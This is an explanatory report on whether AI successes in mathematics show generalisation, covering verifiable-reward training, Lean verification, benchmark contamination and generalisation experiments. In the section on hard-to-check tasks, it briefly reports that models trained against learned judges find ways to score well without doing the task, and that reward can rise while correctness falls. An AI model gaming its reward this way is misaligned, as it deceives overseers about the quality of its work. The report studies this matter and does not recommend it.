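# Does success on hard mathematical problems show that AI systems generalise?

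## The question and the systems it is asked about

During 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems solved open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis. People who accept these results still disagree on what they show. Some see a general ability to solve hard problems, while others see a skill that works only where a computer can check the answer.

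Few specialists now dispute the results. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) called AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, a post written mainly to warn against rushing to use it. Specialists disagree about how far the skill extends, partly because one stage of the systems' training consists of practice on problems with checkable answers.

### How developers train a language model

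The systems are large language models, programs that continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their output depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts.

The first stage is pretraining, which Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*. The model's weights start at random. The program takes a passage of existing text and, at each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then computes the surprise of the token that did come next, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprise of one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 has a surprise of three bits. The average over the passage is the loss, and the program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this passage by passage through a very large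 body of text.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was true. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), still regards it as the main source of what models can do, and in *Perplexity and Intelligence* he describes the other training methods as mostly "harnessing" what pretraining produces. Pretraining is also still improving. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the mathematical results of late 2026 to the later stage of training alone.

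That later stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems, and its weights are adjusted to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they do this, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in detail. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training a model called R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, with no human-written solutions to copy.

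In one training step, the program drew 32 questions and the model wrote 16 separate attempts at each, 512 in all. Each attempt consisted of working followed by a final answer. A checker then marked the attempts. For mathematics, it compared the final answer with the known one; for programming, it ran the code against test cases. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems automatically, writes the general form as r = V(a), where the checker V takes an attempt a and returns a reward r of 1 or 0.

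The program next compared each attempt with the other 15 at the same question, using the formula

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts pass. (This ignores a second, less important reward for laying out the answer in the required format.) The mean is 0.25, so each passing attempt scores about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The program then changes the weights to make token sequences with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable, while limiting how far the model can drift, and draws new questions. R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps.

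If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the mean, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time. Guo and colleagues rewarded the final answer and deliberately did not assess the reasoning, so a lucky guess received the same reward as a sound derivation.

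R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its attempts grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, although nobody had written these behaviours into the training.

### Which problems a computer can check

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the areas where this method applies: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions that a database can answer, and games. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Toner explains why developers concentrate on mathematics and code. If a person has to grade every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the company can pay graders for, and hard problems need expert graders. With an automatic checker, the limit is computing power.

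Toner also distinguishes between whether a problem has a definite answer and whether an answer is easy to check, which people often confuse. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical is a matter of fact, but someone has to run an experiment to find out. A poem that must meet a list of formal constraints has no single right answer, but a program can instantly check whether it meets them. Ease of checking is what matters for training, and this report uses "checkable" and "hard-to-check" in that sense.

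Checkers can also be wrong. A program may pass all its tests and still contain a bug, and training will then reinforce the bug. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives conditions under which a model's reward goes up while its correctness goes down. It also shows that, in general, the information available during training is not enough to detect this, so someone has to audit a sample of answers independently.

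Essays, legal analysis and research plans have no exact checker. Developers can instead use a judge, often another language model, that marks an answer against a list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls such rewards "semi-verifiable" and compares the judge used in training with a more trusted one, but acknowledges that agreement between the two does not show that either is right. Guo and colleagues found that a model trained for long against a learned judge tends to find ways to score well without doing the task, and they used such rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training R1, the successor to R1-Zero.

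### Agents and computing time

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes the next command. The loop ends when the task is done or the budget runs out. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes a related system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes computer programs that construct mathematical objects. The system "evolves" these programs over many rounds in search of better ones.

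Sometimes a person supplies the feedback. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine how he used ChatGPT to work on a 42-year-old open question about an optimisation method. The model kept producing wrong proofs with some correct steps in them. Ryu fed the correct steps back in and threw out the rest. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

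Both arrangements use more computing power after training, when the system is answering. They can use it for a longer chain of reasoning or for repeated attempts at the same problem. Repetition helps even without a checker. When Guo and colleagues had R1-Zero answer each exam question several times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. Toner gives a more extreme case, in which OpenAI's o3 model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle in the ARC-AGI reasoning test and scored 88%.

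A vote among attempts only works if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. With a reliable checker, the right answer only has to come up once. If a model solves a given problem once in a thousand tries, a vote will almost certainly miss the solution, but a thousand independent tries have a 63% chance of including at least one success, which the checker will pick out. This is a large part of why it is hard to judge a system's ability from a single solved problem, because the solution may be the one attempt in a thousand that passed.

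### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

A research-level proof usually has no answer key to compare with, and a human referee may take months to check it. Mathematicians and AI models can instead write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives this library as the main reason to use Lean over its rivals, since new proofs can cite results already in it.

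A small piece of software, the kernel, checks the proof. It rejects a faulty step wherever it came from, so everything else, including any AI that wrote the proof, can be unreliable without harm. In slides on Lean, de Moura gives an example in which he gave the coding agent Claude Code a file with a definition and the statement of a theorem. The agent found a proof, and Lean verified it.

Until recently, the drawback of formal proof was the labour it took. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann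 hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released it as Lean code instead of a conventional paper.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of at least 3. If someone types this into Lean in the obvious way, with a, b and c as natural numbers, the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, since Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement. The dangerous mistake is to add a condition that no numbers satisfy. The statement is then true only because it applies to no numbers, and Lean will accept a short, valid proof that shows nothing about Fermat's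 Last Theorem.

A paper can also come with Lean code that does not cover its main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of them with Lean files. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 such results does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file proves one of the paper's corollaries. Reading a formal statement can also be hard work. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, without a proof, depends on over 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib.

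These are reasons to check the statement before trusting the label, which people can do. For the Riemann proof, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that volunteers used two independent tools to compare the theorem in the code with the expert-vetted statement in Mathlib, and ran the proof through several separate checkers.

### Benchmark questions and open problems

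A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers or a scoring rule. An open problem is a question with no published answer. Several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Mathematicians were impressed, but the problems were, as Quanta Magazine put it, "challenging puzzles with known answers, not open questions".

Benchmark results and solved open problems have nearly opposite weaknesses as evidence. Somebody has already solved each benchmark question, so the solution, or something close to it, may be in the model's training data. An open problem has no published solution to copy, but reports of solved problems usually lack the count of failures that a benchmark provides. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine in the spring of 2026 that the models were achieving "scattered successes among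 a big sea of unreported failures". It is also hard to judge how difficult an open problem was, since generations of specialists have failed to solve some, while others stayed open because hardly anyone tried.

For First Proof, a challenge held in February 2026, mathematicians picked ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in any training data and gave entrants a week to solve them. The models solved over half, with varying amounts of human help.

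### Three questions under one name

"Do AI systems generalise?" covers at least three separate questions, and a person can consistently say yes to one and no to the next.

Nearly everyone who has written about the 2026 results, including some of their harshest critics, agrees that AI can solve problems whose solutions were not in its training data. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, accept that AI is settling important conjectures, but object that a proof ought to give people understanding and that these proofs do not. The opposite view was easier to defend a few years ago, when much of the models' usefulness in mathematics seemed to come from finding forgotten proofs in obscure references.

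Mathematicians disagree about whether AI solves hard mathematical problems by more than search and recombination, meaning trying a great many combinations of known methods and keeping what passes. Tao leaned towards no in the spring, months before the Riemann proof, when he called the models "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit". Nicolás Libedinsky, who worked with AlphaEvolve on the structure of permutations, leaned towards yes and said that a human who had produced its output would count as extremely creative. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, likens the Riemann proof to "Move 37", the move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that startled expert players, and thinks AI has now overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work.

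Toner (2025) found that many machine-learning researchers expected the skill to carry over to hard-to-check problems, at least in combination with new ways of checking, and that less technical people were far more sceptical. Taking a position in between, she guessed that automatic checking would work for only a small share of what people want from AI, but that training with it would help enough for modest, hand-made sets of examples to cover the rest. Guo and colleagues expected machines to surpass people at any task a checker can evaluate, but warned that progress might be slower elsewhere. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar view from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. After the Riemann proof, he expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", which he says includes building better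 AI. He makes no prediction in that passage about problems that no one can definitely test.

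## What it means for an AI system to generalise

A system generalises when it succeeds on problems that differ from those in its training. The difference can be tiny or enormous.

### Kinds of novelty, shown on one type of equation

Finding the roots of a polynomial, meaning the values of x that make it zero, gives examples from most of this range. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used several of the equations below in *OMEGA*, a set of tests of mathematical generalisation.

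Suppose a model has practised on cubic equations such as −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0. The usual method relies on the rational root theorem. If a fraction p/q in lowest terms is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, then p divides the constant term and q divides the leading coefficient. This leaves a finite list of candidates. One of them, x = 5, works, and dividing by x − 5 leaves a quadratic with roots 3 and −4/9.

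The smallest step away from the training data is a new problem of a familiar type, such as 2x³ − 3x² − 11x + 6 = 0. The coefficients are new but the method is the same, and a model that fails here has probably only memorised answers. A harder problem of the same type might be an equation of degree six with large coefficients. The same method still works, but there are more candidate roots to test and more chances to make a mistake.

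A problem can also require a new combination of known methods. One example is finding the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. A model may have practised finding common divisors of whole numbers and, separately, factorising polynomials, but here it has to combine the two. The polynomials factorise as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

Sometimes a problem requires a method that was missing from training. Practice on cubics, for example, does not teach the method needed to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. The equation looks similar, but by the rational root theorem its only possible rational roots are ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none of them works. Substituting x = t − 2/t cancels most of the terms and leaves t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in t⁵. Its solutions are t⁵ = 8 and t⁵ = −4, and both give x = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5), or about 0.196.

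A missing concept is an even bigger obstacle. The equation x² + 1 = 0 has no solution among the real numbers. If a model's training data mentioned no other numbers, the model would have to come up with the idea of a number whose square is −1 to solve it.

Transfer to another field means that practice on polynomials makes a model better at a task that doesn't involve them, such as finding bugs in programs or gaps in legal arguments. Showing this requires comparing the model with a copy that did not have the practice, since the model could have learned about bugs and law in pretraining. The dispute over whether skill on checkable problems extends to hard-to-check ones is about this kind of transfer.

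Whether a method was missing from training also depends on which stage of training is meant. Sun and colleagues kept unconventional methods like the t − 2/t substitution out of the problems they trained the models on, but textbooks contain similar substitutions, and the pretraining data probably included them.

### Why the formal definition is hard to apply

Machine-learning researchers define generalisation with probability distributions. Training problems come from a distribution p_train and test problems from a distribution p_test. If L is a measure of error, the generalisation gap is

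(average L over p_test) − (average L over p_train).

If p_train and p_test are the same, the gap measures only how well a model handles new items of a familiar type. Everything else on the list above can be measured only if the two differ, in which case researchers call the test "out of distribution".

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) compares performance on unfamiliar and familiar problems using a ratio instead of a difference. A ratio of 1 means that the model does equally well on both. The paper adds that the ratio is informative only if the model beats chance on the familiar problems, because a model that guesses everywhere also scores 1.

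For a modern language model, p_train is most of the written record, and the companies do not disclose the details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a given test question, or a close variant, was in the training data. Access to all of that data would not fully solve the problem, because almost any test differs from it in some way and the definition gives no measure of how far. For example, a search for similar-looking equations would put x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0 close to the practice problems, although it needs a completely different method.

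Researchers get around this by limiting what they study. Some train a small model from scratch on text they have filtered. Others take an existing model, add a stage of training whose contents they know, and test only whether the model generalises beyond the data in that stage. Pleiss and colleagues chose a domain in which they could estimate how familiar each problem was.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

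In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that testing skill was the wrong approach, because a developer with enough training data can make a system skilled at almost any task, which hides how well the system generalises. ARC Prize, which promotes the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, quotes his alternative, which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills across a range of tasks. The measure takes into account priors (what the system knew before it started), experience (how much practice it had) and generalisation difficulty (how much the tasks differ from that practice).

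A model that learns to solve cubics from a hundred examples may end up with the same test score as one that needs a million, but it ranks far higher under Chollet's definition. ARC Prize accordingly defines artificial general intelligence as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more. Defining intelligence as efficient learning also has a limit here, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would demonstrate skill without showing how much training it took. The amount of training is relevant to whether machines think like people, but it may matter much less for predicting which problems machines will solve next, provided that developers can afford the training.

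### Chess positions graded by familiarity

Chess suits this kind of research because databases record which positions people have played. Pleiss and colleagues built three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained well-known positions, each of which appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the second, they played 20 random legal moves (10 by each side) from the start and discarded any position found in the database. For the third, they placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, which gave legal positions that would almost never arise in a game.

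They asked each model for the best move and scored its answer with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. The score is how much value the move loses, in hundredths of a pawn, capped at 1,000. An illegal move scores 1,000. The table gives results for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, tested in March 2026 at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Positions | Gemini: average loss | Gemini: illegal moves | Claude: average loss | Claude: illegal moves |
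|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 14.0 | 0.2% | 34.8 | 2.2% |
| Random play | 207.2 | 8.2% | 434.1 | 17.0% |
| Random placement | 728.6 | 51.6% | 829.7 | 72.0% |

The steep fall in move quality is weaker evidence than it looks, because the strange positions may be harder. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised engine that learned by playing against itself without seeing human games, had average losses that ranged from 3.91 in its best set to 53.73 in its worst, a factor of about 14.

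Illegal moves are harder to explain away, because the rules are the same in every position and checking a move against them takes a few simple steps. Leela made none. Pleiss and colleagues rightly regard the illegal moves as their most robust evidence that generalisation failed. They counted garbled answers as illegal moves, and garbled answers make up nearly half of Claude's total, but the pattern held when they read the moves from a second notation that the models had also supplied.

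More reasoning made GPT-5 much better at both familiar and unfamiliar chess. With moderate instead of minimal reasoning, its average loss fell by 77% in well-known positions and by 65% in positions with randomly placed pieces. Pleiss and colleagues point out that the ratio between the two losses grew from about 16 to about 25, and suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. That conclusion depends on comparing the losses by ratio rather than by difference. Their percentages imply that the loss fell from about 846 to 299 in the random positions and from about 51 to 12 in the well-known ones, so the difference shrank from roughly 795 to 287.

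Even so, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost about the value of a knight or bishop per move on the boards with randomly placed pieces, despite writing an average of 17,000 tokens about each board.

### Harder problems and new combinations

Sun and colleagues added a known stage of training to an existing model. They wrote 40 problem generators, each tied to a particular method and adjustable in difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with 7 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time and tested it on problems that differed from the training problems in a chosen way.

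To test whether training carried over to harder problems of the same type, the researchers trained the model on the two easiest levels and tested it on higher ones. On logic grid puzzles, which the untrained model got right 30% of the time, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the trained levels and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 points on harder problems. For greatest common divisors, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4.

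In the test of new combinations, the model practised two skills separately and then attempted problems that needed both. After training, its accuracy on the separate skills was often above 69%, but its accuracy on the combined problems usually rose by 6 percentage points or less. Training on common divisors and on polynomial roots produced no improvement on problems that joined the two, like the one with the answer x² + 1. The two best pairings improved by 7.5 and 15 points.

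Later experiments suggest that the models lacked practice at combining what they had learned. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on pairs of problems, chained so that the answer to one feeds into the other, and testing them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69% on the longer chains, against 40% after ordinary training on single problems. A model with 30 billion weights scored 78%, against 58%.

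*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies a number game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, models handled more numbers than they had trained on and built expressions with shapes they had never used in training. They remained unreliable on expressions that nest deeply to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

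Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if it could not do so before. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that it can, provided the model already has the separate skills. The ability to combine skills carried over to a second task on which the model had practised only the separate skills, a small case of transfer. They also found that training the model to predict the next token of the same data did not have this effect.

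*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Models that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned, through reinforcement learning, to handle chains of three to five parts. Models that had the separate skills but had seen no combined examples did not improve at all. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) favours training on combined tasks because it also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

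This greatly weakens the negative result in *OMEGA*. A developer who wants a model to combine methods can train it on problems that require combining them, and proofs contain many such problems. This approach also illustrates Chollet's complaint, since the ability would come from the added training data.

### Methods and concepts missing from training

Sun and colleagues' hardest test problems, such as the equation x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, looked like the practice problems but needed a different method. Training hardly improved accuracy, which often stayed at 0%. Accuracy rose clearly in only one setting, by 10 points, and there the model was still using the old method, which happened to work on a few of the problems. On unconventional problems about the rank of a matrix, the model scored 70% before training and 30 points lower afterwards, apparently because practising the standard method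 made it less likely to try anything else.

These models had at least read about other methods. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tests whether a language model can discover a concept it has never encountered, in this case zero. To run this test, the researchers had to control everything the model read.

Researchers took a large collection of web text, removed every passage that contained mathematical symbols, and turned most numerals into words. They used this text to train a model with 124 million weights, the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They then gave it 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, none of which had zero as a term or as the answer. The digit 0 did appear at the end of answers such as 10, so the model had seen the symbol. They tested the model on sums like 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

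The model did not generalise to zero, and neither did versions trained without the web text, a much smaller model, or two existing models with about a billion weights. Zeng and colleagues also left each of the other digits out of training in turn. The model did best with the middle digits and worst with 0 and 9, or with 0 and 7 in base 8. The researchers suggest that it can fill in a missing digit between neighbours it has seen in training but cannot extend the pattern past the end.

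Mixing 64 sums involving zero into the 10,000 raised accuracy on the test above 60%, and mixing in 1,024 raised it above 90%. A model first pretrained on the filtered web text needed about 48.5% fewer examples than one that was not, although the text contained no arithmetic. This comes close to directly measuring learning efficiency in Chollet's sense, and it shows that pretraining on language helped with a task well outside the text.

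The test was very demanding. Zeng and colleagues note that more than 2,400 years passed between the Babylonians' use of a symbol for an empty place and a formal definition of zero as a number. Their models also had to answer immediately, without writing out any working.

### Learning rules or learning examples

A model can get the right answers in training without learning the rule behind them. In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether Pythagoras' theorem applied to triangles with various angles. The theorem applies only if one angle is 90°, but models tended to say yes whenever the question contained the words "right angle", even if the triangle did not have one.

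Peng and colleagues thought that the usual training material encourages this. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written solutions, which seldom include the conditions under which their theorems apply. They extracted about 10,000 theorems from the same textbook-style problems, along with each theorem's conditions, its counterexamples and the role each object plays in it. They also extracted more than 8,000 chains of theorems. They then trained one copy of each model on the ordinary solutions and another on the theorems.

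On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 30.6% before training, 23.4% after training on solutions and 39.4% after training on theorems. For Mistral-7B the figures were 40.6%, 44.4% and 55.0%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accepts images, went from 49% to 67% on geometry questions with diagrams after training on text-only theorems, but fell to 39% after training on solutions. On one of the other benchmarks, however, the LLaMA model did better with solutions, and Mistral got slightly worse with theorems.

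The comparison is less controlled than Peng and colleagues suggest, because the conditions and counterexamples add information that the ordinary solutions leave out. One of their examples also shows how hard it is to tell from an answer whether a model has learned a rule. The problem is to solve (x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³. Since 2x − 10 is the sum of x − 3 and x − 7, the equation has the form a³ + b³ = (a + b)³. This simplifies to 3ab(a + b) = 0, so the roots are 3, 7 and 5.

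The theorem-trained model gave these roots, and Peng and colleagues marked it correct. But in expanding the right-hand side, the model wrote 400x instead of 600x. It then wrote a factorisation that is correct for the original equation but does not follow from the previous line, so it got the roots from somewhere other than its written derivation.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The best-known argument that reinforcement learning teaches models nothing new comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the model's k attempts is right.

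Suppose a test has two problems, and an untrained model solves each of them in 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, but with 128 attempts it will almost certainly solve both, so its pass@128 is about 99.9%. Suppose training then makes the model solve one problem in 90% of attempts and the other in none. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, while its pass@128 falls to 50%. The trained model does much better with a single attempt, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

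Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, using models with up to 32 billion weights. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest untrained model overtook its trained version and was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. With enough attempts, an untrained model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

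The researchers also computed how likely the untrained model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that it would readily have produced them. They checked only two problems. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

One objection is that pass@k rewards guessing. If a problem has only 20 plausible answers, a blind guess is right 5% of the time, and 128 guesses will almost certainly include the right answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes the related criticism that pass@k does not measure how reliably a model solves a problem. Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading the model's reasoning on some of the hardest questions. Of 25 questions that the untrained model rarely got right, 24 had at least one attempt with sound reasoning. Guessing therefore does not explain the result on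 those questions, although they were school-level word problems.

In a more serious reply, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making the individual steps of long solutions more reliable. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, that becomes about once in eight. No single step is new, but the model before this training would probably not produce the solution even in thousands of attempts.

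*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes an experiment in which the training set was fully known. Researchers first trained a model on simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve new problems that the original model rarely solved, even when given many more attempts.

The two sets of findings are compatible. The untrained models could occasionally solve most of the problems in Yue and colleagues' benchmarks, and on such problems training mainly improves reliability and can narrow the range of approaches. When a problem needs many steps in a row, greater reliability at each step can take a model from never solving it to solving it often. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

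Even if Yue and colleagues were entirely right, their finding would not show that the models fail to generalise. The base models could already solve many problems they had presumably never seen. The finding would mean that this ability came from pretraining, in line with Pachocki's view.

### How far these results apply to the models of late 2026

Most of these experiments used little training and models that were small or old by the end of 2026. Sun and colleagues trained on 1,000 problems per experiment, while DeepSeek's R1-Zero made over five million attempts during its training. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would reverse their result. They suggested that to find new methods, models might need to interact with tools over many turns, as agents now routinely do.

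The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current systems can do. Sun and colleagues also tested four of the leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems became more complex. On one letter-counting task, dozens of attempts produced no right answers, although a simple program could solve it by tracking 36 cases. As matrix problems got harder, R1 used less of its reasoning for calculation and more for guessing, yet the calculations it did perform were more accurate. The guessing looks more like a bad habit, which developers can train away, than a limit on ability.

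Zeng and colleagues concluded from the failure with zero that there is much to learn from simple settings before models can "truly contribute new mathematical results". Models have since contributed many such results, but a proof can be new even if every concept in it is old. The experiment is still relevant to the narrower question of whether a model can invent a concept, because none of the larger systems has had a training set clean enough to test this.

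The chess results are the most recent and come from the largest models, but those models ran at their lowest reasoning settings. The results show that a leading model of February 2026 could break simple rules in unfamiliar positions when it answered quickly. They don't include the same model reasoning at length, and reasoning made a large difference to GPT-5's performance.

Successes in small models carry over to larger ones better than failures do. If a model with 4 billion weights can learn from chains of two problems to solve chains of three, a much larger one probably can too. When a small model fails, the cause may be its size, the amount of training or the lack of room to reason, and only repeating the experiment on a larger model can rule those out.

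## What a benchmark score shows

Outsiders cannot repeat most of these experiments on the largest models, but they can give those models tests. In December 2025, two members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible, argued about how much a high score on such a test would show. One of them made a forecast that was out of date within a year.

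### An argument about FrontierMath

The test was FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI. *AI in math*, also by Epoch AI, describes it as a set of expert-level problems for finding the limits of the best systems. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. Research mathematicians wrote the hardest group, Tier 4, and Epoch AI said some of these problems could take an expert weeks. The best score on Tier 4 at the time was 18%, by a version of Google's Gemini.

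Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, wrote that optimism about AI rested on "contrived, abstract benchmarks with poor construct validity". In another forum discussion, she said she would be impressed if language models came up with correct new ideas in science or some other field by themselves. Another member asked whether a score of 40% on Tier 4 would suggest that they were close to doing this in mathematics. Bouchard saw little connection between such a score and coming up with new ideas.

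The step from the score to research depends on four premises:

- The score is genuine, so the model worked out the answers and did not remember them.
- The problems call for the same abilities as research.
- A machine needs those abilities to solve the problems, as a person does.
- Research does not require much else that the problems leave out, such as months of persistence.

FrontierMath's defender claimed only that a good score should raise a doubter's estimate "by a non-trivial amount", not that any of these was certain.

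### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, answers or close variants appear in a model's training data. A model trained on a question and its answer may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. Developers can delete exact copies of a question, but a translation or a version with different numbers is harder to find.

A modest leak can distort a score badly. Suppose a share c of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, while it can solve a share a of the rest. Its score is then

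s = c + (1 − c)a.

If a quarter of the questions have leaked and the model answers all of those correctly, an overall score of 40% means its accuracy on the remaining questions is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%, which is half its overall score.

FrontierMath was open to this suspicion because OpenAI had access to answers, which caused a scandal when it became public. The defender expected the objection and pointed out that a Google model held the record. OpenAI's access also does not prove that anyone trained on the answers, although outsiders cannot rule it out.

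The usual safeguard is to keep some questions private and compare the scores on the private and public ones. This works better with a large private set. With only 20 private questions, a model that can solve 20% of such problems will score between 5% and 35% about 95% of the time.

The objection has much less force against the open problems that models solved in 2026 than it had against the scores of 2025.

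### Whether the problems resemble research

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability people take it to measure. Bouchard's main example of a test that lacks it was the IQ test. She wrote that language models had scored above 100 for years but could not do most of what people with such scores can do.

The defender thought this comparison was unfair to FrontierMath. Psychologists designed IQ tests so that scores would correlate with other abilities in humans, and nobody should expect the same correlations in a machine. The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems tried to make them resemble their own work. Mathematics also suits this kind of test unusually well, because mathematicians do pose precise problems, and proving the right statement is a contribution in itself. On this view, a high FrontierMath score is better evidence of research ability than passing the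 bar exam is of the ability to work as a lawyer.

Solving FrontierMath problems only partly resembles mathematical research. Someone has already solved every problem, so each has a known answer, and the model has to supply only that answer, not a proof. A mathematician has to choose the problem, may spend weeks trying to prove something false, and has to convince others of the result.

In an interview before the Riemann proof, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that he saw the models' inability to carry out long tasks as the biggest obstacle to good independent research. He said that developing a new technique may amount to combining a hundred known things, which takes time, but he was not sure that time was all it required.

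Litt also found that the models' ability varied widely between areas of mathematics. They were better than he was at proving certain inequalities, where writing code helps. In algebraic geometry, they mostly searched the literature for something close to the problem and added one or two steps. An average score over many fields doesn't show this difference, so a researcher in algebraic geometry would learn little from it.

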